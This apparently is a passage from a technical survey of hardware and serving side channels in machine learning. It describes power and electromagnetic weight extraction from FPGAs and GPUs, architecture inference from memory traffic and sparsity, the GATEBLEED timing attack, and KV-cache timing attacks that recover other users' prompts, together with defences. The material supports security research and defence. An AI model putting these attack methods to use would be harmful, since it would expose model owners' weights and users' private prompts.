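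An attacker who controls the inputs can sometimes make a parallel accelerator behave more like a serial processor by setting all inputs but one to zero, because elements that receive only zeros do almost no data-dependent work. Gongye and colleagues used this method in 2024 on a highly parallel accelerator and recovered weights from the first two layers, but only for filters with a single input channel and a single output channel.

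This method would not help against the array that Brosch and colleagues built, because the one nonzero input goes to every element and they all keep working. The method is also harder to use deep in a network, where each layer's inputs are the outputs of earlier layers and the attacker cannot set them directly.

### Folding on an FPGA

FPGA designers often use folding to set how many elements a layer uses, making each element compute several neurons in turn. A layer with 64 neurons has 16 elements working at once with a folding factor of 4, but only four with a factor of 16. Folding saves space on the chip but takes more time, and based on the results above, it could also make a power attack on the layer feasible.

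An attacker can also recover the folding factor. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, did so using voltage sensors on an FPGA shared with the victim network. Meyers trained a classifier on traces from one board and tested it on a second board of the same type, using 26 combinations of network and folding factor. Knowing the folding factor also made it possible to work out the number of neurons in each layer.

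An attacker could use this information to judge which layers have few enough active elements to be worth attacking. But the accelerators in the study run all their layers at once, so the other layers would still add noise even when the target layer has only four active elements. Meyers concludes that weights remain much harder to recover than the architecture, particularly on highly parallel FPGA designs.

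### Extracting weights from a graphics processor

Graphics processors run far more operations at once than these small arrays, and the exact timing of those operations can vary between runs. *BarraCUDA* nevertheless reports recovering weights from two NVIDIA Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and cameras. The attack correlates electromagnetic emissions with the running sums inside each layer.

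On the Jetson Nano, whose GPU has 128 cores, the researchers attacked FP16 weights in the first two convolutional layers of a network based on EfficientNet, an image classifier. The number of traces needed varied widely between weights, but 20 million were enough for every weight they tested. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports around 15 million traces for this attack, recorded over ten days. Both figures are of the same order of magnitude as the more than ten million traces that Qaiss and colleagues needed for a first layer in simulation.

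The attack on the Nano worked with the probe either over the chip or beside it, near parts of the power supply. In the second position, the probe probably picked up activity from much of the GPU, so the attacker did not have to isolate a few cores. This is consistent with the limits that Brosch and colleagues found, because GPU threads often apply the same weights to different parts of an image, and millions of extra traces can reduce the resulting noise.

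The second module, the Jetson Orin Nano, has 1,024 cores and ran INT8 weights. Collecting the traces took one day instead of ten, despite the larger number of cores. This does not show that INT8 leaks more, because the two GPUs have different designs and the INT8 attacker also chose the inputs. When the module processed images in batches of 16, collecting and aligning the INT8 traces took five days, compared with two days for single images.

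Once the traces were ready, each INT8 weight took about five minutes of computation to recover. At that rate, recovering the 77,360 weights of the small classifier described at the start would take about 269 days on one graphics card, although an attacker could divide the work among many cards. This estimate assumes every layer is as easy to attack as the first, which the experiments did not establish.

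*BarraCUDA* used random weights rather than trained ones. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attack on a network with random weights from the same range. From the fourth convolutional layer onwards, the network's values became too large for FP16, so the attack could not recover the deeper weights. The attack reached much deeper in a trained network of the same design. Tests with random weights can therefore make the later layers of a real model look safer than they are.

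### How Kraken turns parallel work into signal

*Kraken* (Horvath et al., 2026) recovered INT8 weights from Tensor Cores, GPU units that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. The attack targeted the first layer of a small two-layer image network on a Jetson Orin Nano, using a probe close to the chip. It needed far fewer traces than *BarraCUDA*, even though Tensor Cores do more work in parallel than the ordinary GPU cores that *BarraCUDA* targeted.

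The improvement came from predicting power use more accurately. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time. In this network, one Tensor Core instruction combined 16 sets of inputs with weights from eight filters to produce 128 results, and each weight affected 16 of them.

An attacker who predicts only one result has to treat the other 127 as noise. Horvath and colleagues instead calculated how many register bits each of 16 related results would change, and added those numbers. The sum accounts for 16 of the 128 contributions. If all the contributions were equal and independent, this would raise the squared correlation from 1/128 to 16/128 and reduce the number of traces needed by a factor of 16.

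The eight filters shared their inputs, as in the FPGA array, so their contributions were not fully independent. But the two studies are compatible, because eight weights per input is below the limit of about 15 that Brosch and colleagues found in simulation.

The researchers gained more by combining measurements from different moments. A convolution reuses its weights at every image position, so one trace contains many calculations that depend on the same weight but have different noise. The researchers merged the measurements from two or three of these moments and compared the result with the sum of the corresponding predictions.

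*Kraken* gives two figures for the average number of traces needed with the warp prediction alone, 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. Both are well below the millions that *BarraCUDA* needed. In one example that combined three sets of results, the correct weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces, but this figure is for a single weight rather than an average. Horvath and colleagues say that finding the best probe position still matters most.

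The researchers recovered all 288 weights of the first layer by choosing the inputs and setting three of every four to zero, so that each result depended on only one unknown weight. Otherwise, the attacker would have to guess four weights together and would probably need more traces. They did not extract a complete model, which they describe as a remaining challenge because of the computation it would take.

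### The far-field experiment

In a separate and much more tentative experiment, Horvath and colleagues looked for weight leakage at a distance. They ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B, with weights in BF16 rather than INT8, on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card and recorded the card's emissions with an antenna 100 centimetres away, behind glass.

The researchers targeted one weight in each of three first-layer matrices and assumed the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. They used 4,000 different inputs and averaged 500 recordings of each, for a total of two million traces. Among 5,106 candidates, the correct weight ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

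These rankings are much better than chance, so some information about the weights reaches the antenna. But the attack recovered only one of the three weights exactly, even when given seven neighbouring weights. An attacker also cannot set a language model's internal inputs to zero, as in the near-field attack, because the model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. Horvath and colleagues say exploiting the far-field leakage is not yet practical.

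An attacker might not need to recover every weight. Many developers adapt a public language model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, and only those would be secret. The attacker would then have fewer weights to recover, but the experiment did not recover any such set.

### Which mapping choices matter

The number of different weights in use at once matters more than the number of elements. Suppose the example classifier runs its first layer, which has 16 filters, on an array of 16 elements. The table shows three ways to divide the work, assuming all elements contribute equally to the measurement.

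| Work done at one moment | Different weights in use | Results that depend on each weight | Consequence for CPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 filters at 1 image position | 16 | 1 | just above the simulated limit for shared inputs |
| 4 filters at 4 image positions | 4 | 4 | within the range where the FPGA attack worked |
| 1 filter at 16 image positions | 1 | 16 | every element adds to the signal |

All three mappings keep 16 elements busy. In the last one, an attacker who adds up the predictions for all 16 positions has no noise from other weights. By this reasoning, the first mapping protects the weights best against a measurement of the whole chip, although the published experiments did not compare mappings of the same layer.

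The number of active elements can also change from layer to layer. The classifier's final layer has ten outputs, so the first kind of mapping would leave six of the 16 elements idle. Ten active elements is above the limit measured on the FPGA but below the simulated limit. Structured pruning could have a similar effect. If it removed half the filters from the first layer, at most eight different weights would share each input, whether the compiler left the spare elements idle or gave them other image positions.

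Reuse over time also helps the attacker. With 32 by 32 image positions, each first-layer weight is used in 1,024 steps per image, whereas a final-layer weight is used only once. The FPGA experiment covered fully connected layers, so its limit of eight elements may be too optimistic for convolutions, where an attacker can combine many moments from one trace. This reduces random noise but would not remove the confusion among weights that share every input.

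A mapping that hides the weights may protect the user's data less well. Many elements processing the same input could strengthen the signal for an attacker who knows the weights and wants the input. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes an attack that recovers images from a convolution with known weights. If the accelerator processes the red, green and blue channels one after another, the attacker gets a separate trace for each colour, while parallel processing mixes them. The researchers had to amplify the victim circuit's signal because their board was not designed for power measurements, so the experiment does not show how well the attack would work on an unmodified accelerator.

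A probe placed close to the chip can remove much of the protection that parallel work provides. If 16 elements use 16 different weights but the probe picks up only four of the elements, its signal mixes four weights instead of 16. What the attacker can recover then also depends on where the mapping places the work on the chip. In the *Kraken* experiment, all the GPU's active processor blocks leaked weights, but not every block leaked all of them, so an attacker may have to measure at several positions to recover a whole layer.

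## What do sparsity, operator fusion and early exits reveal through timing and memory traffic?

The power attacks described so far mostly assume that the attacker already knows the model's architecture. An attacker can infer it from memory traffic, because the amount of data a chip moves for each layer depends on the layer's dimensions. Skipping zeros or stopping early makes traffic or timing depend on the input as well, so the user's data can leak. Operator fusion removes some of the evidence, but compilers apply it so predictably that it offers little protection by itself.

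### Layer sizes in a dense accelerator

A dense accelerator does the same work for every image. It usually keeps weights and intermediate results in external memory. Someone who taps the connection to that memory can record the address and time of each access, and whether it is a read or a write. Encryption hides the values but not this information.

*Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-channel Information Leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018) shows how to work out the architectures of image classifiers from records of memory traffic. When the chip reads back addresses it has recently written, a new layer has begun, because one layer's output is the next layer's input. Addresses that the chip only reads hold weights. The attacker can therefore separate the layers and count the bytes of input, weights and output in each.

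In the first layer of the small INT8 classifier described at the start, the attacker would count 3,072 bytes of input, 432 of weights and 16,384 of output, excluding biases. A colour image has three channels, so if the layer has C filters of F × F pixels, then 3 × F² × C = 432 and F² × C = 144. The possible filter widths are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, with 144, 36, 16, 9, 4 and 1 filters respectively. Each output channel has 16,384/C pixels, which must be a square number if the output is square. That rules out 144, 36 and 9 filters. Four filters or one would give an output 64 or 128 pixels wide, larger than the 32-pixel image. This leaves 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, which is correct.

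Larger networks leave more candidate architectures. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, Hua and colleagues were left with 24. In one, the second layer has 256 filters of 5 by 5, followed by pooling; in another, it has 64 filters of 10 by 10 and no pooling. Both versions of the layer have 614,400 weights and 43,264 outputs, so they produce the same volume of traffic. The 64-filter version needs only about 7 per cent fewer multiplications, so an attacker would need precise timing to tell them apart.

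An attacker can choose between the candidate architectures by training them. The 24 candidates for AlexNet reached accuracies between 46.5 and 58.8 per cent, so many of them would be usable substitutes. SqueezeNet, a more compact network, had 329 possible architectures, but assuming that its repeated modules were identical reduced these to nine.

The caches of ordinary processors leak similar information. Software libraries compute a layer as tiled matrix multiplications, and the number and size of the matrices depend on the network's architecture. *Cache Telepathy* (2018) describes an attack that infers those sizes from cache activity. For a VGG network, the attack narrowed more than 10^35 possible architectures to 16.

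### When zeros make traffic depend on the image

ReLU turns many activations into zeros, and some accelerators save memory and time by storing only the nonzero ones. Suppose the classifier's first layer stores one byte for each nonzero output, plus one bit per position to mark whether the output there is zero. If half of the 16,384 outputs are zero, the layer writes 8,192 + 2,048 = 10,240 bytes. If another image produces 40 per cent zeros, it writes about 11,880 bytes.

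These volumes no longer give the layer's dimensions directly, so the calculation above fails. But they now reveal how many outputs are nonzero, which depends on both the image and the weights. Hua and colleagues found that an accelerator that removes zeros in this way leaks weight values, because an output appears in the traffic or disappears from it when its weighted sum crosses zero. Maji and colleagues exploited the same crossing on a microcontroller, detecting it through timing.

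Removing weights before deployment does not by itself make timing or memory traffic depend on the input, because the same weights are missing for every image. The input leaks only if the chip selects what to skip while it runs.

*SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) analyses an attack called HuffDuff, which uses the number of nonzero outputs to find filter sizes. The attacker supplies images that are all 0 except for one pixel set to 1, and moves that pixel from the edge towards the middle. When the pixel is in the middle, every filter position that covers it produces an output. At the edge, some of those outputs would lie outside the image, so the count is lower.

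A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. If a filter is 2k + 1 pixels wide and has no zero weights, a lit pixel at position a affects a + k outputs when a is at most k. After that, it affects all 2k + 1 outputs until it reaches the last k positions. The table gives the number of nonzero outputs for four filters with no negative weights.

| Filter | Pixel 1 lit | Pixel 2 lit | Pixel 3 lit | Pixel 4 lit |
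|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wide, no zeros | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 wide, no zeros | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 wide, weights 2, 0, 1, 0, 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 wide, no zeros | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The first and third filters both settle at a count of 3, so an attacker cannot tell them apart from that number alone. However, the count levels off at pixel 2 for the narrow filter and at pixel 3 for the wide one. This position is k + 1, whether or not the filter has zeros in the middle. Zeros at the filter's outer edge could mislead the attacker, but in a layer with many filters, it is unlikely that every filter has them.

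Shrivastava and Sarangi reproduced this pattern with filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide at several levels of sparsity, and in a five-layer version of the digit classifier LeNet. The effect was strongest in the first layer and weakened with depth, though deeper layers still leaked some information. Deeper layers are harder to attack partly because each layer spreads the pixel's influence further. After two layers with 3-wide filters, one pixel can affect five outputs, so the attacker has to account for the earlier layers first. The demonstrations used small examples, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for the accuracy of an attack on a large pruned model.

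### Guessing the answer from the number of zeros

The same counts can expose what a user's image contains. *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (Wu, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the attacker has a copy of the victim's model, which anyone can get if the model is published. The attacker runs their own images through the copy, records the number of nonzero activations in each channel, and trains a small model to predict the class from those counts. The attacker then applies the small model to the counts from the victim's memory traffic.

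The table shows how often the attacker's first guess matched the victim's classification. In the grouped version, the attacker could count only groups of eight activations that contained at least one nonzero value. This imitates a cache that loads several values at once.

| Victim network and dataset | Random guess | Exact counts | Grouped counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
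| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 64.1% | 40.6% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.1% | 24.4% | 19.7% |

Skipping whole channels also leaked information about the input. In a small CIFAR-10 network that chose which channels to compute for each image, an attacker who knew which channels were skipped could guess the image's class correctly 61.6 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues simulated all of these attacks and leave open whether they would work on real systems. The attacker must also be able to tell how much traffic belongs to each channel.

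### Hiding the compressed sizes

Encrypting the weights does not stop HuffDuff, because the number of nonzero outputs stays the same. Padding a layer with zeros also fails, because the compressed format leaves them out.

SparseLock hides the compressed sizes instead. It compresses and encrypts each tile of data, then packs several tiles into a bin of fixed size, which the chip always fetches whole. In a simple version with 4,096-byte bins, the two images above would both need three bins for the first layer's output, although their compressed sizes differ by about 1,640 bytes. An image that produced 70 per cent zeros would need only two bins, so a coarse count could still leak. Wu and colleagues' grouped results show that coarser counts can remain informative, although their groups were far smaller than these bins.

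Shrivastava and Sarangi ran statistical tests on their design's traffic and report very little leakage. The design was about 47 per cent faster than DNNCloak, an earlier protected accelerator, though they also report the gain as 1.71 times. Much of the improvement comes from better compression. Because DNNCloak is also protected, the comparison does not show how much the protection would slow an ordinary accelerator.

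### What fusion hides

Operator fusion reduces the number of separate operations an attacker can see in a memory trace. When a convolution and its ReLU run separately, the ReLU produces its own memory traffic. It reads no weights and writes as many values as it reads, so an attacker can easily recognise it as an elementwise operation. Fusing the two removes that traffic from the trace.

The result is still predictable. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) used the compiler TVM to search for the best way to run one convolution on a graphics processor, with 200, 400 and 800 trials, and TVM chose the same schedule each time. An attacker with the same compiler and hardware can therefore record traces of many fused networks in advance and train a model to recognise them, much as attackers could find vulnerable code bits in advance by compiling their own models.

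NeurObfuscator is designed to make the trace misleading. One of its methods, selective fusion, limits how many operations the compiler may merge, so a convolution, an addition and a ReLU can appear as three operations in one place and as one in another. Another method splits a layer into smaller ones whose results add up to the original layer's output. A third adds zeros to a layer's output. The result is unchanged, but the compiler fuses the additions into the preceding layer, which then appears larger than it is.

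A search program combined eight such methods within a limit on running time. For ResNet-18, the attacker's predicted sequence of layers needed 44 corrections to match the real one, more than twice the number of layers in the network, while the whole model took only 2 per cent longer to run. In a separate test, a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels looked like one with 207 and 93, and that layer also took 2 per cent longer. Both results come from combinations of methods, so they do not show how much selective fusion achieves alone. Limiting fusion also slows the network, because separate operations take noticeably longer than a fused one.

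These errors are specific to attackers who rely on a trained sequence predictor. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) argue that fusing and splitting layers enlarges the attacker's search only moderately, because four basic quantities remain visible: the volume of traffic, the running time, how often the chip reads each byte, and how much other traffic passes between writing a value and reading it back.

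They also argue that dummy traffic is easy to remove. If a defence adds a random amount N to a layer's true volume X, an attacker who learns the average of N can subtract it from the average of repeated measurements to recover X. The attacker can also discard dummy data that no later layer reads, and favour layer sizes that are common in published networks. With these methods, the researchers broke six earlier defences, including NeurObfuscator and DNNCloak, in at most 60,000 runs each. They estimate that this would take eight to ten hours on a real chip.

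NeuroPlug both scales the data volume X and adds noise N, so the attacker sees CX + N, where C depends on how well the data compresses. An average of 10,000 bytes could come from a 20,000-byte layer compressed by half or a 12,500-byte layer compressed by a fifth. Compression gives HuffDuff its signal, but it helps hide the volume once fixed-size bins conceal the exact sizes. An attacker who chooses the input might still estimate C in the first few layers, so the design mixes random data into those layers. By the researchers' calculation, this makes the attacker's search about 10^70 times larger, and the design runs 15 per cent faster than DNNCloak. They do not consider power or electromagnetic attacks.

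Deeper fusion could remove some of the evidence. In *ISOSceles*, Yang, Emer and Sanchez describe an accelerator that runs consecutive layers of a sparse network at the same time, so each layer's output passes to the next without leaving the chip. They designed it for speed, not security, but in the example classifier it would keep the 16,384-byte output that identified the first layer out of off-chip traffic. An attacker who saw only the 432 bytes of weights could not rule out any of the six filter widths.

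### What tiling and data reuse add

The repeating memory traffic of a tiled layer can reveal how the compiler divided the layer. In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi treated the order of tile accesses in the first layer of VGG-16 as a signal and calculated its frequencies. Three peaks appeared, one for each of the nested loops that process the layer, and their positions gave the loop sizes. Tiled layers reread some data, so an attacker who wants a layer's true size has to count distinct addresses, not just total traffic.

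The mapping inside the accelerator can reveal more. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) studies two common arrangements. In a weight-stationary design, each processing element keeps one weight until it has finished every multiplication that uses it. In an output-stationary design, each element keeps one running sum until the output is complete. Both save energy because neighbouring elements pass inputs along instead of fetching them again.

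That reuse depends on the filter's width. Suppose four elements in an output-stationary design compute four neighbouring outputs. For the first weight, they read inputs 1 to 4. For the next weight in the same row, they need inputs 2 to 5, but they can pass 2, 3 and 4 between them, so the chip reads only input 5. When the filter moves to its next row, the elements need four new inputs. A filter two pixels wide therefore produces the read pattern 4, 1, 4, 1, and one three pixels wide produces 4, 1, 1, 4, 1, 1.

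Weerasena and Mishra used such patterns to recover the complete architectures of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and the object detector YOLOv2, although recovering the pooling layers required assumptions about which settings designers typically use. Traffic to external memory had only narrowed AlexNet's architecture to 24 candidates.

This attack also requires more access because the reuse happens between an on-chip buffer and the processing elements, where someone tapping the external memory connection cannot see it. Weerasena and Mishra cite one danger, malicious circuits that a supplier could add during design or manufacture. They worked with generic versions of the two arrangements, so a commercial chip with a different mapping might produce less distinctive patterns.

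### Early exits and a matrix unit that falls asleep

An early-exit network has an extra classifier partway through. If that classifier is confident enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers, which saves time on easy inputs. Anyone who can time the replies may learn which inputs produced a confident answer. This matters for privacy because models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so a fast reply may suggest that an input was one of them.

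Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that making both paths take the same time does not solve the problem on recent Intel server processors. These contain AMX, a unit in each core that multiplies INT8 or BF16 matrices. When AMX is idle, the processor turns it off in stages to save power (power gating), and waking it takes time. The same multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit is warm, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after increasingly long idle periods.

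In the attack, a program on the same core as the victim waits for the network to process an input, then times its own matrix multiplication. The multiplication is slower if the network exited early, because AMX has been idle for longer than it would have been if the network had run all its layers. Filling the spare time with other work does not hide the early exit unless that work also uses AMX.

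The test used a six-layer digit classifier with an exit after the second layer, where the two paths took essentially the same time. Over 20,000 trials, the attacker identified the path correctly 99.72 per cent of the time and mistook 0.54 per cent of full runs for early exits. The signal weakened when the exit skipped fewer layers. Given a random early exit and a random full run, the attacker could tell which was which with a probability of 1.0 when the exit skipped four layers, above 0.997 with three and 0.85 with two, where 0.5 means guessing.

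A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to only some of its subnetworks, leaked in a similar way. Kalyanapu and colleagues built one with two experts, the larger of which had 24 layers. The attacker always identified the active expert when the two differed by at least eight layers. Accuracy fell to 90 per cent with a gap of five layers, 69 per cent with three and 46 per cent with two, which is no better than guessing. A model whose experts are all the same size should therefore be much harder to attack this way.

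The attack could also help determine whether a sentence was in a language model's training data. On a 24-layer model with an exit after layer 12, it was right 81 per cent of the time, recognising 78 per cent of training examples and wrongly flagging 16 per cent of others. Inferring membership is less reliable than detecting the exit, because the model also answers confidently on some unfamiliar sentences. Total running time in this model also differed by about 500,000 cycles, or a quarter of a millisecond, which the researchers consider enough for an attacker to measure over a network.

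Quantisation might reveal a model's number format, because some software listed by Kalyanapu and colleagues uses AMX for INT8 models but not for FP32 ones. They identified this from the code and did not include it in their reported attacks. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes a related attack that exploits how AMX's speed can depend on the values it multiplies. According to Kalyanapu and colleagues, this happens in the unit's lowest power state and reveals how many of the values are zero.

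Keeping AMX permanently in one power state stops GATEBLEED but has a drawback. The attack still works if the processor's clock speed is fixed, its ordinary sleep states are turned off or its power is limited.

| Fixed state of AMX | Extra power | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 12% | none |
| First power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Second power-saving stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Fully off until needed | none | 35% |

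The researchers consider it more practical to turn AMX off whenever the core switches to another program, so that it is always cold when the next program takes over. They estimate that this would use 2 to 12 per cent more power, depending on how often the core switches. Lenovo, the maker of the tested server, released a firmware update in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants, which exploit the longest wake-up times.

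## How do shared caches and batches leak one user's data to another?

A service that reuses work between customers may answer one user faster because of what another typed, and the first user can detect this by timing their own replies. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, not a probe or code running on the server. Reply time here depends on another user's earlier input, whereas with early exits it depended on the input being processed. Quantisation can also leak data between users who share a batch, by changing the numbers in a reply instead of its timing.

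### How a fast reply reveals a match

Before writing its first token, a language model processes the whole prompt in a stage called prefill. Prefix caching shortens prefill by reusing blocks of the KV cache from an earlier prompt that began with the same text, so one bit flip in a shared block can affect many requests. vLLM labels each 16-token block with a hash, a short code calculated from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash, so two blocks match only if their prompts are identical through the end of that block.

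Suppose Ana sends a prompt of 2,112 tokens, which fills 132 blocks, and Ben later sends the same text from another account. The server has already cached those blocks, so Ben's first token arrives sooner. If Ben's text differs from Ana's in the second block, only the first block matches and the server processes the other 131. Ben can therefore tell from the delay whether someone recently sent his exact text.

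The difference is easy to measure on a quiet machine. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a seven-billion-weight model on an A100 GPU. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when a 2,119-token prefix was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. The gap was larger with a different program on an Apple M4 chip, 1,861 milliseconds against 173, so the leak does not depend on one program or kind of hardware.

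The time a correct guess saves depends on where the secret is in the prompt. If a long, fixed introduction ends with an account number, even a wrong guess matches the introduction, so a correct one saves only the time to process the last block. That is less than a millisecond at the rate Addagada measured on the A100. If the account number comes first and 2,000 tokens of known text follow it, a correct guess saves about 110 milliseconds.

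Sun and Xiao (2026) note in *Where the Savings Go* that commercial providers already limit this kind of sharing to one organisation, workspace or account. But a reseller or an application may send many customers' requests through a single account, and the limit does not separate those customers from each other.

### What the first attacks recovered

The attacks PROMPTPEEK, EarlyBird and InputSnatch used cache matches to recover the text of prompts. All three rely on the attacker and the victim sharing a cache that still holds the victim's text.

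PROMPTPEEK relies on the order of replies. Some servers give priority to the waiting request whose beginning has the longest match in the cache, so a correct guess overtakes the dummy requests that the attacker sends around it. The attacker can then extend the guess one token at a time. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a success rate of 95 per cent for whole prompts, using 148 to 306 requests per token. The method depends on that scheduling rule, and many servers handle requests in order of arrival.

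EarlyBird measures the time to the first token, so it needs no particular scheduling rule. Chu and colleagues cite an average success rate of 89 per cent and about 113 requests per token. Recovering text one token at a time is much harder if the cache stores only multi-token blocks, because a 16-token block has about 10^83 possible contents with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. Addagada points out that recent versions of vLLM no longer allow one-token blocks.

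InputSnatch avoids most of this guessing by targeting prompts that follow a template. If the attacker knows all of the prompt except an eight-digit account number, there are only 100 million possibilities, whatever the block size. Under realistic limits on time and requests, InputSnatch recovered diseases from medical prompts in 62 per cent of cases but symptom descriptions in only 13.5 per cent. It also worked against semantic caches, which return a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one.

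The success rates of the three attacks are not comparable, because filling in one field of a known form is much easier than recovering free text.

### When the server is busy

Other users' requests can hide the time that a cached prefix saves. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) tested this on a vLLM server that real users were still using. It timed pairs of requests, one before and one after the text entered the cache, while other programs added artificial traffic.

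Abu Bakar measured the signal as the difference between the average times, divided by their typical spread. It was 0.78 without artificial traffic, 0.21 with two programs sending requests and 0.08 with eight. The drop from two programs to eight was not statistically significant. Caching still saved work, but the waiting times became less predictable.

Another experiment varied how much of each test request's running time overlapped with artificial traffic. The table gives selected results. Guessing would score 50 per cent in every column. The second column compares randomly chosen cached and uncached replies, which is closest to what an attacker with a single reply faces.

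| Overlap with artificial traffic | Random cached reply faster than random uncached reply | Cached reply faster within a pair | Majority of nine pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.0% | 69.5% | 89.5% |
| 18% | 58.6% | 63.9% | 80.9% |
| 39% | 56.4% | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| 61% | 53.1% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| 99.5% | 57.4% | 58.4% | 69.9% |

Abu Bakar calculated the last column assuming the pairs are independent. By the same formula, 90 per cent accuracy requires 11 pairs without artificial traffic, nearly 60 at almost complete overlap, and about 650 at 61 per cent overlap.

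An attacker may not be able to repeat the test, because the first guess puts the attacker's own copy of the text in the cache. A second attempt would then be fast whether or not the victim had sent the text. Unless the server has deleted that copy, the attacker has to decide from one reply, and at 61 per cent overlap that is little better than chance.

The partial recovery at the highest load also appeared when Abu Bakar alternated between load levels, so a change in background traffic over the day is a less likely explanation. The recovery may occur because constant traffic slows both requests in a pair about equally, while intermittent traffic may slow only one. The signal was weaker when the number of simultaneous requests fluctuated more, which is consistent with this explanation but is only a correlation.

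The signal also weakened on a two-GPU vLLM system, from 3.42 to 0.51. Tests with SGLang, another serving program, were inconclusive. Abu Bakar warns against treating heavy traffic as a defence, because an attacker can wait for a quiet period.

### Reading a match from the requests behind it

Sun and Xiao found a signal that remains detectable under much heavier traffic. Serving programs process a limited number of tokens in each step and start the next step immediately if requests are waiting. When a cached prefix shortens one request, every request queued behind it is processed earlier too. On an idle server, a 1,024-token prefix match made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

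An attacker can send short requests before and after a guess and observe in which step each one finishes. Even a small time saving from a cache hit can move a request into an earlier step. Sun and Xiao measure success as the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of that answer when it isn't. This advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. With a 16-token match on an idle server, timing the guess itself gave an advantage of 0.07, while timing the requests behind it gave 0.987.

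The researchers then replayed recorded traffic from a commercial service on one vLLM server. At loads up to half the server's capacity, the attack had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Under the same loads, timing the guess itself gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for the 1,024-token text. This agrees with Abu Bakar's finding that the usual measurement fails on a busy server, but the attack's success means that this failure offers little protection.

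At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had already deleted the victim's text to free memory. Rotating requests among four servers also reduced the advantage, to at most 0.11 for a single guess for a 1,024-token text, but it also deprives customers of much of the cache's benefit.

Sun and Xiao did not test a commercial service, and their attack can only confirm a guess. A positive answer is also less reliable when few guesses are in the cache. At up to half of capacity, the attack wrongly reported a match in one of 782 trials. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, a positive answer is right at least 62 per cent of the time if one guess in 100 is in the cache, but that minimum falls to 14 per cent if only one in 1,000 is.

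### Separating users' caches

The most direct defence is to prevent one user's text from matching another's in the cache. A server can do this by including a secret value, called a salt, in the key of the first block. Each key depends on the one before it, so all the later keys change too, and the keys for Ana's and Ben's identical prompts no longer match. In KVGov, Addagada's design, the server derives the salt from the user's identity and its own secret. vLLM already accepts a salt with each request.

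Calculating the key this way takes only about 1.3 microseconds longer. In Addagada's simulation, attack success fell from 100 per cent to zero. Addagada acknowledges, however, that the simulation's design guarantees both figures. The evidence for the defence is the cryptographic argument that an attacker cannot produce another user's keys. Salting does not protect semantic caches, where similar questions match even if their keys differ.

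The main drawback of giving each user a separate cache is that users can no longer reuse each other's cached data. When Chu and colleagues separated the caches, the first token took 2.3 to 8.9 per cent longer with a 13-billion-weight model and 8.3 to 38.9 per cent longer with a 70-billion-weight model. The slowdown depends on how similar the users' prompts are. In two of the datasets they examined, the rate of reuse between users was 9 per cent in one and 63 per cent in the other.

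As a compromise for prompts that begin with the same instructions, Addagada proposes sharing those instructions and applying the salt from the first private block onwards. Addagada estimates that this would keep 93 per cent of the time saved for 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, and 63 per cent with 1,500 shared tokens. Addagada extrapolated both figures from the A100 measurements and did not build the system. An attacker could still find out whether someone had recently used the shared instructions.

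Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV, which shares a cache block between users only if its checks find no personal information. Every new block starts as private. Simple rules check it for items such as phone numbers, a small language model checks for less obvious cases, and the main model reviews those that remain uncertain. SafeKV can make a shared block private again if it detects suspicious reuse. The checks run in the background, so users do not wait for them.

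In conversations containing personal data, separate caches increased the time to the first token by 50 per cent on Qwen3-235B and 118 per cent on DeepSeek-R1. SafeKV reduced these increases to 12 and 34 per cent. Across the tested workloads, the server processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second with SafeKV as with separate caches. In more than 94 per cent of attempts on average, the attacker could not reliably distinguish cached from uncached text.

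That protection depends on recognising sensitive data. The small model was about 97 per cent accurate on ordinary examples of personal data, but only about 50 per cent accurate on longer prompts with more context. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 90 per cent on those prompts, but it reviews only the cases where the small model's confidence is low, so it cannot correct mistakes the small model makes with high confidence.

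An attacker can also learn what a user asked about by identifying which public text the system retrieved to answer the question. Sun and Xiao set up an assistant that looked up Wikipedia passages to answer questions. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question could identify which of four passages the assistant had retrieved 97 per cent of the time when the server was idle and 85 per cent of the time when it was at half capacity.

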